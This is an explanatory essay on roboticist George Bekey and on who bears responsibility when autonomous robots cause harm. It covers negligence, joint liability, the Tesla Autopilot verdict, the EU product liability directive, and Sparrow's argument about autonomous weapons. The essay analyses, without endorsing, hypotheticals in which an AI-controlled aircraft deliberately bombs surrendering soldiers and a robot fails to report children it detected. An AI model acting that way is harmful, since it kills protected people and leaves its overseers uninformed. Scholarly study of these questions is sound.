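# George Bekey on Who Is Responsible When Autonomous Machines Cause Harm

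## Who was George Bekey, and where did he write about responsibility for robots?

George Bekey (1928–2024) was an American roboticist who founded the robotics laboratory at the University of Southern California (USC). Late in his career he turned to robot ethics, the study of the moral and legal questions that robots raise, including who is responsible when a machine that makes some of its own decisions injures or kills someone. When an ordinary tool causes harm, responsibility usually falls on the person who used it or the company that made it. Responsibility is harder to assign when the machine chose the harmful act, because the user may not have ordered that act and the maker may not have foreseen it. Bekey and his co-authors considered the responsibility of designers, manufacturers, owners, procurement officers and commanders, and asked whether the robot itself could ever be responsible.

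### From models of pilots to military robots

Bekey's doctoral thesis was on mathematical models of people who operate complex systems. In *Robots and Ethics*, a 2010 interview, he explained that the aim was to represent how a pilot, for example, turns a change in what he sees into a movement of the control stick. Ballon and Yortsos write in their memorial tribute for the National Academy of Engineering that in 1962 he received his doctorate from the University of California, Los Angeles, and joined USC. He and his students at USC went on to model drivers keeping to a single lane, years before the current interest in automated transport, according to *George A. Bekey*, an entry in ETHW, an online history of engineering.

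Bekey also did military work early in his career, at a Los Angeles aerospace company where he developed a hybrid analogue-digital computer to simulate the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile. He then largely left the military field until he needed money for robots. Most of his robotics funding came from the National Science Foundation, but in the 1990s the US Defense Department gave him several large contracts and grants. He was pleased to have them because they supported his laboratory and doctoral students, but he grew increasingly uncomfortable with the work.

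"I was increasingly disturbed by the way robots were being used," Bekey said in the interview. He said he meant no direct criticism of the American military, and he did not argue against military robots as such. He considered himself patriotic and thought countries need a defence structure as long as they cannot settle all their disputes peacefully. He was also unhappy with his own profession. He said engineers concentrate on technical problems and tend to ignore social ones, and that people in the West are then surprised when something built for a good purpose does harm, as they were with Alfred Nobel's invention. He joined a committee on robot ethics in the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE, the international body of electrical engineers.

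After forty years as a full-time professor, Bekey taught part-time in the biomedical engineering programme at California Polytechnic State University in San Luis Obispo (Cal Poly), according to USC's *George Bekey*. The ethics project started there when he read in a news item that Patrick Lin, a philosopher who had recently joined Cal Poly, was interested in the ethics of nanotechnology and robotics, and got in touch with him. They wrote a proposal, the Office of Naval Research funded it, and Keith Abney, another Cal Poly philosopher, became the third author. Defence money had made Bekey uneasy, but it funded his best-known work on ethics. By 2010 he hoped to study robots in health care next, where he thought ethics was more neglected.

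### The texts, and how much of them is Bekey's

Seven publications carry his views on the subject, or views to which he put his name.

- Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, surveyed the risks and ethical problems of battlefield robots for the Office of Naval Research. The title page gives 20 December 2008 as the date. The Ethics + Emerging Sciences Group's *Ethics Report on Autonomous Military Robots Released* (2009), a press release from the authors' research group at Cal Poly, announced publication on 2 February 2009.
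- Lin, Bekey and Abney (2009), in *Robots in War*, brought the report's catalogue of issues to an academic readership. Much of the wording is the same, with small changes for an international audience: where the report has the President of the United States among the people one might blame, the chapter has a nation's president or prime minister.
- "Robots and Ethics" is the 2010 interview. It belongs to a collection by Dabringer, in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, who put questions about military robots to engineers, philosophers and others.
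- "Robot Ethics: Mapping the Issues for a Mechanized World" (2011), by Lin, Abney and Bekey, introduced the field to readers of the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. It sorts the issues under safety and errors, law and ethics, and social impact.
- Lin, Abney and Bekey (2012), in *Robot ethics*, collected papers by many hands for students, policymakers and industry. Bekey was one of the three editors and wrote a chapter, "Current Trends in Robotics: Technology and Ethics".
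- In 2016 he joined Gianmarco Veruggio and Fiorella Operto, two Italian pioneers of the field, for the chapter on roboethics in the second edition of the *Springer Handbook of Robotics*, a reference work for engineers.
- "Artificial Intelligence and the Ethics of Self-Learning Robots" (2017), with the philosopher Shannon Vallor, took up robots whose behaviour comes from training. The contents list from OUP Canada puts Vallor's name first.

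The interview is the best evidence of what Bekey himself thought, since he speaks alone in it and answers direct questions. His chapter in the 2012 volume is the only other item on the list that he wrote alone. According to the contents list in Lin (2011), *Robot ethics book released by MIT Press*, other people wrote the volume's chapters on responsibility: Gert-Jan Lokhorst and Jeroen van den Hoven on responsibility for military robots, and Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, on the law. An editor need not agree with his contributors, so we can learn little from the book about Bekey's own answer. The 2011 article is weaker evidence than its three names suggest, because it grew out of the volume's introductory chapter, according to a preview carried by Stanford CIS (2011), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford, and Lin wrote that chapter alone. Veruggio and Operto had written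 the handbook chapter for the first edition without Bekey.

Most of the arguments about responsibility come from the naval report, so attributing its ideas to Bekey takes more care. Its contents list assigns no section to any one author, and the three men signed the preface together. In the footnotes, Lin and colleagues credit Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen for the section on programming morality, and they say that many of the discussions draw on the pair's book *Moral Machines*. They credit Asaro for the section on law and responsibility. Wallach, Allen and Asaro had all worked on the project as consultants. Asaro's share in the law section was probably large, since it quotes an old complaint that corporations have "no soul to damn and no body to kick", and his chapter in the 2012 volume is titled "A Body to Kick, But Still No Soul to Damn". Bekey endorsed that section by signing the report,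 but his signature doesn't establish it as his personal theory of liability.

The section on risk, which contains the report's main argument about moral blame, has no such credit. A philosopher is more likely than Bekey to have drafted it, because it draws on Immanuel Kant and the ethics of consent, and because in the 2012 volume Abney wrote the chapter on ethical theory while Bekey wrote the one on technology. Nothing in the report confirms this, however. Bekey's contribution is clearest in the definitions, which quote and cite his 2005 textbook, *Autonomous Robots*.

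### What counts as a robot, and in which of its functions

In the interview, Bekey defined a robot as "a machine that senses, thinks and acts". The term excludes living organisms and programs that only run on a computer. A robot is a physical system that takes in information through sensors, processes it with its own computing resources, and uses actuators (motors and other devices that move things) to affect the world. Bekey deliberately kept the word "thinks" vague, using it for everything from a yes-or-no decision to functions that emulate human intelligence.

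The naval report gives almost the same definition, but it requires the machine to think "in a deliberative, non-mechanical sense". Lin and colleagues so exclude the cruise missiles, torpedoes and mines of their day, though they allow that a future mine able to tell one target from another might count. Two years later Bekey, speaking for himself, saw no use in separating "intelligent ammunition" from robots in general. His own definition is wider, so the question of who is responsible for what a robot does applies to more weapons.

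A machine is autonomous if, once someone has activated it, it can operate in the real world for extended periods without external control, at least in some of its functions. The core of this definition comes from Bekey's textbook. One objection is that a robot is always under external control because a programmer wrote its instructions. The co-authors responded by stipulating that, for the purpose of the definition, programmers and designers do not count as external controllers, and a robot may be autonomous even if its program and surroundings together determine everything it does. This stipulation only settles how the word is used and does not absolve programmers of responsibility. Elsewhere in the same report, the co-authors discuss at length what designers and manufacturers may owe for a bad design.

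They also considered a rival measure of autonomy from Patrick Hew, of Australia's defence science organisation, who counted how long a system runs before it checks back with a human. On that scale, an armed landmine has infinite autonomy. The three authors rejected the measure for their purposes because a landmine makes no choices, and they thought the ethical trouble comes from a system's ability to make choices that nobody predicted or wanted.

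Bekey's most useful remark for identifying who is responsible comes from the interview, where he discussed the Predator, an American military drone. He said that a system may be a robot in some functions and not in others. The Predator is a robot in its take-off, navigation, landing and stability, but not as a weapon, provided that a human decides to fire and controls the missile's release. If the military handed that decision to the machine, the Predator would become a robot in this function too.

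If a Predator strays off course and crashes into a village, the failure is in navigation, which the aircraft performs as a robot. No pilot chose the course, so an investigator has to look to the people who designed, tested and maintained the navigation system, and to whoever relied on it when sending the aircraft out. If the same aircraft navigates perfectly but its missile destroys the wrong house, the inquiry starts with the person who decided to fire and the orders he had. Anyone who had already classified the whole Predator as "autonomous" or "remote-controlled" would begin one of these inquiries in the wrong place. Lin and colleagues make the same connection in "Robots in War", writing that it may matter for responsibility "who, or what, makes the decision for a robot to strike".

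Real cases will not always divide so neatly. Bekey listed target recognition among the functions an automated weapon can perform itself. Suppose software marks a truck as hostile, and an operator with a few seconds to decide and no other information approves the shot. The operator has decided to fire, but relied entirely on the software's judgment. Bekey's method still helps identify two functions and two groups of people to question, but it does not determine how to divide the fault between them. That requires a rule of apportionment, which the report takes from product liability law.

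### Blame, compensation and punishment

"Who is responsible?" can mean several things, and the answers may differ for the same accident. Someone is morally responsible for an act if it is appropriate to blame or praise them for it. Someone who is civilly liable must compensate the people harmed, and someone who is criminally guilty can be punished by the state.

Lin and colleagues use two imaginary robots to distinguish civil from criminal responsibility. One is a toy that shoots little plastic missiles, on which several small children choke to death. Their parents would sue the manufacturer for money. The other has a built-in bomb and kills a number of people on a public street. The government would find, arrest, prosecute and punish the individuals behind it. A civil wrongdoer owes something to the people he harmed, but a criminal owes a debt to society as a whole, so the state may punish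 him whether or not he has compensated his victims.

Owing damages does not by itself make someone morally to blame. A toy maker may owe damages for a danger it should have foreseen but did not, and one can still ask whether any particular engineer in the company deserves blame. Criminal guilt is closer to moral blame. According to the report, only a moral agent, a being that can make moral judgements and choose its actions accordingly, can commit a crime. If no moral agent acted, there may be harm but no guilt, as in an accident or an act of nature. When a robot is not a moral agent, a prosecutor therefore has to find a guilty human, and sometimes there may not be one. Partly for this reason, the authors thought civil law was more relevant than criminal law to the robots of 2008.

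Their definition of autonomy deliberately leaves out moral responsibility, free will and personhood, and they remark that moral and legal responsibility differ. They return to responsibility in the section on risk, where they reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could properly be held responsible for an autonomous robot's war crime. Their reply relies on a much stronger notion, Kantian autonomy, which is the freedom to choose one's own final goals as well as the means to them. A sentry robot that guards a perimeter for weeks without external control is autonomous by the report's definition. But it lacks Kantian autonomy as long as other people have fixed its goals and it cannot change them, so the three authors decline to blame the robot and turn to its commander.

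## Who is liable when a civilian robot injures someone?

In the naval report, Lin and colleagues apply the law that already covers toasters and cars to robots that hurt someone at home or at work. They treat the robot as a commercial product, without assuming anything about its intentions or consciousness, and anyone it injures can sue the manufacturer for compensation. The companies that sold the toy robots Furby and AIBO were already subject to these rules, and Lin and colleagues think they almost certainly paid lawyers for advice on them. The co-authors concede that such cases may not be the most philosophically challenging in robot ethics, but they expect them to be the most common.

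### Warnings and proper care

They rely on the legal concept of negligence, the failure to take the care that the law requires. A manufacturer can be negligent if it knows of a danger and does not warn its customers. The maker of the missile-shooting toy might avoid liability by printing a choking warning on the package. A manufacturer can also be negligent about a danger it did not know of, if the danger was obvious or easy to foresee. This is harder to prove, and the injured person's lawyers often have experts testify that the company should have seen the risk.

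A warning label protects a manufacturer less than this account suggests. American courts often also ask whether the company could have removed the danger through a different design at a reasonable cost. If so, a warning may not protect it from liability. The co-authors also leave strict liability out of their discussion of products. Under that rule, well established in American product law long before 2008, a company can owe compensation for a defective product even if it was careful. The omission matters because most of the difficulties they later describe concern what a careful manufacturer could have known.

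A company accused of carelessness often replies that it did what similar companies do. Lin and colleagues call this the industry-standard defence and find it weak. It compares a company only with its peers, so it doesn't establish how much care the company owed, and it gives designers no guidance on how to build a robot. They conclude that the robot industry should write standards that ensure proper care, and make this one of its top research objectives. Another weakness is that the first company to sell a new kind of robot has no peers to point to.

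Bekey's complaint that engineers neglect the ethical consequences of their inventions is another reason to distrust the defence. In the 2010 interview, he said that engineers do add fail-safe features, but often only after some damage. For example, he said that manufacturers put fences and enclosures around factory robots only after one in Japan malfunctioned and killed a worker. He compared this to a common American belief that a town installs a traffic signal only after a car has killed a child at the junction.

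Bekey gave no name or date for the accident in Japan, and one accident and a popular belief cannot establish how a whole profession behaves. But if he was right, common practice in the industry is least protective when a robot first injures someone, which is also when a manufacturer would most want to cite that practice in court.

### What a manufacturer can foresee

In the same answer, Bekey also gave engineers an excuse. He said that just as Microsoft cannot predict every malfunction of a new operating system before releasing it, nobody will be able to predict everything a highly intelligent robot might do wrong. He imagined a household robot that sees a parent physically punishing a child, mistakes this for violence it must prevent, and harms the parent. He expected designers to patch their robots after problems appeared, and to be constrained by cost, competition, tradition and the law.

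These two complaints have opposite legal consequences, because engineers were negligent if they ignored a danger they could have foreseen, but have a defence if nobody could have foreseen it. A court has to decide which was the case in a given accident. Bekey's own example shows how the answer can change with time, since a manufacturer will find it harder to call a hazard unforeseeable once a well-known roboticist has described it in print.

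Lin and colleagues explain in their 2009 chapter why even conscientious engineers have difficulty predicting what a robot will do. They reject as outdated the belief that a robot will do only what people have programmed it to do. One person could once write and understand a whole program, but teams now write programs with millions of lines of code, and no member knows all of it. Parts of such a program may interact in ways that nobody expected or tested, so no one can be certain what a given command will do. Complexity alone may produce behaviour that nobody programmed, and a robot that learns from experience is even harder to predict.

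Testing reduces the danger but does not remove it. Every new technology has errors that its makers correct in the next version, which the co-authors call the "first-generation problem". This is tolerable for internet software, because the early mistakes are not too serious and a company can send out a patch. A robot's mistake, however, may kill someone before its makers can correct it. Rigorous testing before release therefore seems morally correct, but it cannot guarantee that a robot is free of error. The test site is usually simpler than the place where the robot will work, and nobody can test a complex program in all its possible uses. People who buy ordinary software routinely find errors that the testers missed.

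The chapter is about battlefields, but a busy kitchen or pavement also differs from a laboratory in ways testers cannot list in advance. By 2011 Lin and colleagues had extended their survey to robots throughout society, "from security to sex".

None of this gives manufacturers a general excuse. Asaro (2016) writes in *The Liability Problem for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that a court may treat a problem as foreseeable if the manufacturer knew of it, a reasonable person should have foreseen it, or standard industry practice would have revealed it. The manufacturer need not have foreseen the exact programming error. A company that knows its software contains undiscovered faults can foresee that the robot will some day move when it should not, and can limit its speed and force or fit a stop button. Asaro does not think unpredictability alone is an insurmountable problem, because the law could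 hold liable the people who introduce it, or those people could manage the risk. He thinks cases are harder when an unpredictable machine also acts without a user whom the law would normally hold to account.

### The user and the owner

Designers cannot prevent every injury, because buyers will use robots in all sorts of ways. Lin and colleagues think users must take responsibility for those choices. An owner's instructions may be the main cause of an injury even if the robot inflicts it. A court may also find that a user knowingly assumed a robot's risks by choosing to use it.

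That last defence works only against people who chose to accept the risk. A guest, a small child or a passing cyclist did not, and a robot that moves among the public endangers many people like them.

The co-authors also propose a rule for owners based on the law of agency, which allows one person to exercise another's legal powers. If an athlete's agent signs a contract on his behalf, the contract normally binds the athlete as if he had signed it himself. Many robots could similarly count as agents, making whoever gives a robot permission to act for them responsible for what it does. The co-authors suggest that legislators might make this responsibility explicit. They add that the law should not burden owners so heavily that people avoid robots, or unfairly protect manufacturers whose poor designs contributed to the harm.

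The second proviso is essential. Suppose a family tells its robot to carry soup to the table, and a fault in the balance software tips the bowl over a guest. The family authorised the trip but had no means of finding the fault. If permission alone determined liability, the family would pay for the manufacturer's mistake.

The comparison with agents also fits contracts better than injuries, for which employers are the closer comparison. Asaro describes where an employer's responsibility ends. If a delivery driver hits a parked car on his rounds, his employer pays, but if he has taken the truck to visit a friend, the driver, not the employer, is responsible. A robot has no money and cannot be sued, so if its owner escapes liability because it strayed from its task, the injured person can claim only from the manufacturer. Agency law therefore gives a clear answer when a robot does what its owner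 asked, but is much less help when it does something else.

### Dividing one award among several parties

Often both the design and the owner's instructions contribute to an accident. The law can then divide fault, for instance 10% to one party and 90% to another, as courts commonly do after traffic accidents. Lin and colleagues think this could be useful for robots, which combine parts from many sources. Poor object-recognition software might contribute to an injury along with a bad camera, a weak battery or a faulty actuator. They conclude that engineers must consider how their component could interact with the others, including when one of them partly breaks down.

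In a hypothetical case, a warehouse robot runs over a visitor's foot. Its vision software is poor at recognising people near the floor, its camera blurs in dim light, and the owner has carelessly told it to hurry through an area open to visitors. A court awards the visitor $1,000,000 and assigns 50% of the fault to the software maker, 20% to the camera supplier and 30% to the owner. The camera supplier is bankrupt and can pay nothing.

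| | Share of fault | Pays under separate shares | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software maker | 50% | $500,000 | $1,000,000 to the visitor, of which it recovers $300,000 from the owner |
| Camera supplier (bankrupt) | 20% | Nothing | Nothing |
| Owner | 30% | $300,000 | $300,000 to the software maker |
| **Visitor receives** | | **$800,000** | **$1,000,000** |

If liability is split into separate shares, each party owes only its own percentage, and the visitor loses the $200,000 that the bankrupt camera supplier cannot pay. Under joint and several liability, the visitor may demand the whole sum from any one of the three. He chooses the software maker, which recovers what it can from the others and ends up paying $700,000, its own share plus the supplier's.

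Under this second rule, Asaro explains, the injured person can seek damages from the party with the most money. The report describes the rule more loosely, as one that holds all parties "equally responsible for compensation", which could be misread to mean that each of the three would pay a third, or about $333,000. Asaro also predicts that manufacturers that may have to pay for everyone's mistakes will try to stop customers from modifying their robots, which would hold back hobbyists and open-source developers.

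### A jury divides the fault: Benavides v. Tesla

Lin and colleagues concluded in 2008 that product liability laws were "informative but untested" for robots with significant autonomy. *Legal Issues with Robots*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, also reported that nobody had yet tested existing product liability law on robots. American juries have since begun to do so with cars.

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Drivers using this driver-assistance system are supposed to keep watching the road, but McGee looked away and went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Neither of them had chosen to use a Tesla, so nobody could say that they had assumed its risks.

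In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla, according to Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The jury held Tesla partly responsible because its technology had enabled McGee to look away and had then failed to warn him that the road was ending, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Tesla found partially liable for fatal 2019 crash, hit with $243M in damages*. These reasons correspond closely to the two forms of negligence in the naval report. Axios' *Tesla ordered to pay millions over deadly Autopilot crash* (2025) reports that this was the first time anyone had held Tesla partially liable for the misuse of Autopilot.

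The jury set compensation at $129 million. Tesla owed only its own third, about $43 million, so this was a case of separate shares. But the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, more than four fifths of it as punishment, although it had the smaller share of the fault. The naval report assigns compensation to civil courts and punishment to criminal courts, a division that does not account for punitive damages in a civil case.

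Tesla (2025) asked the court to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. It argued that the car was not defective and that McGee was the sole cause of the injuries. It also said that it had no duty to warn, that it had given extensive warnings anyway, and that no failure to warn had caused the crash. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026).

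By July 2026 the case was before a federal appeals court. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to void the judgment, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, as the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026). That limit would reduce the punitive damages to roughly $128 million. The attorneys general argued that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. Lin, Bekey and Abney had worried about the same effect, but on owners. A Florida Senate bill that stalled in committee in March 2026 would have limited the liability of companies that make driver-assistance systems, the kind of protection that Lin, Bekey and Abney warned against in their other proviso.

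The verdict supports the report's view that courts can divide fault between a careless user and a flawed design, but it is a weaker test of the law on autonomous robots. The driver was still in charge while using Autopilot, so the jury could assign most of the fault to a negligent human. It could not have done so if the car had been carrying a sleeping passenger and no driver.

### The European rule from December 2026

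The European Union has changed its product liability law with such products in mind. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 replaces a 1985 law and is due to apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product, whether built into a robot or downloaded, though the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

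A manufacturer's responsibility continues after the sale. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning or acquire new features. A manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale, if the cause was software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control.

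The directive's rules on proof address programs that nobody fully understands. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume a defect, or its causal link to the damage, once the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may then try to prove the opposite. In a negligence case, a manufacturer might argue that its program was too complex for it to have foreseen the accident, but under the directive that complexity can make it easier for the injured person to prove a claim.

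A manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, unless a member state has removed this defence. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so a manufacturer could not rely on the industry-standard defence that Lin and colleagues criticised, which is that its competitors did the same.

The directive also favours the injured person when several parties are at fault. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and they owe no less because another person contributed to it. If the warehouse robot's vision software was defective, the visitor could claim the full $1,000,000 from its maker despite the owner's careless instruction. If a European court had found Autopilot defective, it could not have limited Tesla to paying a third of the compensation on the grounds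 that McGee was inattentive, but the directive would have given it no basis for adding $200 million as punishment.

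## Who answers for an unlawful killing by a military robot?

An unlawful killing in war raises the question of criminal guilt, which a court doesn't have to settle when it divides the cost of an accident among several companies. In their 2009 chapter, Lin and colleagues ask whom we should blame and punish when an autonomous robot causes unauthorised harm. They list the designers, the manufacturer, the procurement officer, the robot's controller or supervisor, the field commander, the nation's president or prime minister, and the robot itself.

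An army could stipulate that the commanding officer is ultimately responsible, but the co-authors warn that this may oversimplify matters. If a design fault went undetected because of inadequate testing, perhaps the procurement officer or the manufacturer should be responsible. The co-authors don't choose among these candidates, and they describe the chapter as a survey of issues that have no easy answers.

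The 2008 naval report contains the same list and the same warning, almost word for word. A few pages earlier, however, Lin and colleagues reply to Robert Sparrow and answer much more firmly that the commander who deployed the robot is to blame, with narrow exceptions. They do not reconcile the two positions. Since the report already contained both, the 2009 chapter does not record a change of mind.

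### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an aircraft controlled by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and want to surrender. It has reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources or that the bombing would frighten other soldiers. It makes no targeting error, and its orders were clear. A human pilot who did this would face war crimes charges.

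Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He thinks we owe our enemies this minimum of respect, and that the relatives of those killed are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why. He accepts that nobody is to blame for some accidents. But he argues that using a weapon is wrong if its nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible for the people it kills.

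He then considers who might be responsible for the bombing. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But if they warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong targets, whoever deploys it takes on the risk. A machine that learns will also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

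Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands off target. Sparrow accepts this for the weapons of his day. But he argues that if a machine really chooses its own targets, the commander's orders influence but don't determine what it does, and at some point it becomes unfair to blame the commander. He also thinks the machine can't take the blame, because he doubts that it could suffer in the way that punishment requires.

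Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes decisions that his commander does not control, but is too immature to be held responsible for them. Sparrow expects autonomous weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future. An army could still assign responsibility to the commander, but it would risk punishing him for something he could not control. Using these weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they may kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

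Requiring a human to approve every attack would avoid the problem for a time. Sparrow predicts that armies will face pressure to drop this requirement, because combat is getting faster and an enemy can disrupt the communications link between a weapon and its operator. Even with the requirement, a pilot may have to rely on a computer to identify hostile aircraft.

### The slave-morality reply

Lin and colleagues first consider a comparison with upbringing. We let parents raise a child for a military career, and we let the army accept the grown child as a volunteer, so why shouldn't an army train a robot and send it into service? They recognise the likely objection, which is that the child grows up free to choose another path and the robot does not. Their main reply relies on this lack of freedom. They assume that military robots have a "slave morality", meaning that other people fix the robot's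 final goals and the robot chooses only the means. The argument has five steps:

1. An agent deserves blame for an act only if it has Kantian autonomy, the freedom to choose its own final goals.
2. A robot with a slave morality lacks that freedom, so it does not deserve blame. It is a tool.
3. People are responsible for their choice of tools.
4. The commanding officer chose to deploy the robot.
5. The commanding officer is therefore to blame for the robot's crimes, unless they resulted from deliberate misprogramming or faulty manufacture that he did not know about. In that case the programmer or manufacturer is responsible.

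One objection is that Nazi soldiers also pleaded that they were only following orders. The co-authors respond that a soldier, or even a human slave, can disobey, however harsh the penalty. A properly programmed robot could disobey only by mistake.

They do not think machine learning changes the conclusion. A robot may revise part of its program as it learns better ways to reach its goals, provided that it can never change the part that contains the goals themselves. For a military robot, those goals include the laws of war and the rules of engagement. They insist that nobody should build a robot able to rewrite its most basic goals, because doing so would be extremely dangerous and would move moral responsibility from the commander to the robot.

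*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, supports the second step. According to the post, autonomous weapons inherit their goals from us, so they cannot commit war crimes and can only malfunction or make mistakes.

### Is the reply fair to the commander?

Sparrow can accept much of this, because he also believes that machines will never be fit to take the blame. His objection is that the commander may lose responsibility without the robot gaining it, as happens with child soldiers. The co-authors argue that learning does not transfer responsibility from the commander to the robot, but they do not address the possibility that neither is responsible.

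The argument for blaming whoever chose to use the robot depends on the claim that people are responsible for their choice of tools. This is plausible for a rifle, because the soldier who fires it also picks the target. Choosing a less predictable tool means taking a risk, and whether someone deserves blame for taking it depends on what he knew and how carefully he weighed the risk.

Suppose tests show that a robot kills someone unlawfully once in 10,000 missions and that human soldiers do so once in 5,000. An officer sends the robot for that reason, and it kills a prisoner. Lin and colleagues think an army may deploy robots once extensive testing shows that their mistakes are, on average, no worse than a typical soldier's. The officer has followed that advice and chosen the safer option, yet under their rule he is still to blame for the killing. If we excuse him because he took proper care,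 there may be nobody to blame, as Sparrow feared.

The exceptions do not solve this problem. They cover deliberate misprogramming and faulty manufacture, but it is unclear whether they cover an honest programming error or harmful behaviour that sound software learned in the field. The commander could no more have foreseen either of these than a hidden factory fault. The report's later warning about oversimplification is more helpful, because it draws attention to the people who tested and bought the robot.

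In *Lethal Military Robots*, Royakkers and Olsthoorn (2018) defend the report's conclusion with a different argument. They hold that the commander is normally responsible, even when the robot learns, because a human still decides whether to deploy it. To answer the objection that this is unfair, they cite Champagne and Tonkens's proposal for a "blank check", in which a sufficiently senior officer agrees in advance to answer for whatever the robot does, as one of the burdens of high rank. If nobody is willing to accept this, the army should not use the robot.

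Under this arrangement, the relatives would know from the officer's signature who had promised to answer for the killing, and an officer whose career was at stake would probably insist on thorough tests. But agreeing to be punished does not make someone guilty, and Sparrow thought the relatives should also learn the reasons for the killing.

Royakkers and Olsthoorn concede that there will sometimes be nobody to hold responsible. They cite Müller's argument that such rare cases do not justify a ban, since in civil life we expect only due care from the people involved. This is a better answer to Sparrow than slave morality, because it does not require an officer to take the blame for something he could not foresee. Sparrow himself allowed for occasional accidents without a culprit. The disagreement is then largely about how often careful people would deploy a robot that kills unlawfully, which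 tests and experience could help to establish.

In *On the Moral Responsibility of Military Robots*, Hellström also questions whether responsibility must move from one party to another. An officer who gives an order is still responsible even when a subordinate also bears some responsibility. Similarly, commanders, soldiers, engineers and politicians might share responsibility for what a robot does. On this view, even if a robot deserved some blame, its commander could still be to blame too.

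Hellström also suggests that a society might collectively accept responsibility for its war robots, as it does for traffic. Decisions about speed limits and road design contribute to deaths, but we rarely hold anyone responsible, because we think the benefits of traffic outweigh the harm. The comparison is weak for foreign civilians, who may get no benefit from the robots and have no vote in the country that sends them.

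Hellström expects people to blame robots more as robots become more autonomous. He cites a 1995 study by Friedman and Millett in which 21% of participants held a computer morally responsible for wrong decisions in two scenarios, one about radiation treatment and one about job applicants. But he says that being inclined to blame a machine does not justify blaming it. He also takes seriously the worry that people will use robots to escape blame.

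### Can the laws of war be fixed goals?

The slave-morality reply also assumes that engineers can put the laws of war into the part of the program that never changes. Elsewhere in the report, the co-authors say that these laws and the rules of engagement leave much room for contradictory or vague instructions. The 2009 chapter uses the rule to minimise collateral damage as an example. May a robot kill one high-ranking combatant if five civilians will also die? Must it hold its fire if it expects civilian deaths to exceed half the number of combatant deaths? Lin and colleagues say that a robot may need specific numbers to follow the rule, and that nobody has precisely defined them.

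Someone would have to choose those numbers. An engineer who sets a limit of two civilian deaths for each combatant makes a judgement that would otherwise fall to the officer ordering the attack, and he shares responsibility for the strikes the limit permits. If senior officers approve the figure, they share that responsibility too. The more precisely others have specified the robot's goals, the less reasonable it is to place all the blame on the field commander.

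The alternative is to let the robot learn how to apply the rules. Lin and colleagues consider this when they ask whether the rules of engagement and the Geneva Convention can be reduced to algorithms, or "more plausibly, algorithms plus machine learning". But such learning blurs their distinction between fixed goals and learned means. Suppose a robot has a permanent rule against attacking civilians, and it learns on one front that men carrying long objects at night are usually combatants. On another front, it kills farmers carrying irrigation pipes. A ban on rewriting goals would not have prevented this, because the robot kept its rule and changed only whom the rule protects.

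### The house with children

Both the report and the chapter describe a commander who orders a robot to attack a house where insurgents are hiding. The robot can sense through walls and detects many children inside. Because it is programmed to minimise civilian casualties, it refuses the order. In the 2010 interview, Bekey predicted a different outcome for almost the same situation. He said that, with the computers of the time, the conflicting instructions would most likely make the robot's computer lock up, and the robot would "freeze in place".

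The two versions need not contradict each other. A robot can refuse the order if its designers gave the rule about civilians priority, but it may freeze if they gave it no way to resolve the conflict.

The refusal is harder to reconcile with the claim that a properly programmed robot cannot intentionally disobey. One solution is to treat the rules of engagement as orders from a higher authority, so that the robot obeys the army by refusing the officer. Responsibility for the refusal then lies with the people who gave the rules priority. The co-authors ask who would be responsible for what happens after a refusal but leave the question open.

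Who is responsible depends on what happens next. If the robot is right about the children, and the insurgents escape and later kill a patrol, those deaths are a consequence of the army's own rule and perhaps nobody has done wrong. If the robot mistook a recording for children's voices, investigators should look at its design and testing. If it reports the children and the commander then orders an air strike, he cannot claim he didn't know about them. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage, so civilian deaths alone would not make the strike unlawful. The commander would be responsible for judging whether the expected harm was excessive.

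The robot may freeze when an order to attack conflicts with a rule to spare civilians. Nobody chose this outcome, but it could have been foreseen, because such conflicts often arise when fighters hide in houses. The programmers should have provided a way to resolve the conflict, and the people who tested and bought the robot should have checked for one. A commander who knew of the defect and sent the robot anyway shares the fault.

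A robot that freezes without reporting what it has found could cause the deaths it was meant to prevent. The commander might assume it had broken down and send an aircraft to bomb the house, killing the children the robot had detected. Unless he had reason to suspect they were there, the people who built the robot without a way to warn anyone would be more to blame than he was.

### Military directives and UN talks

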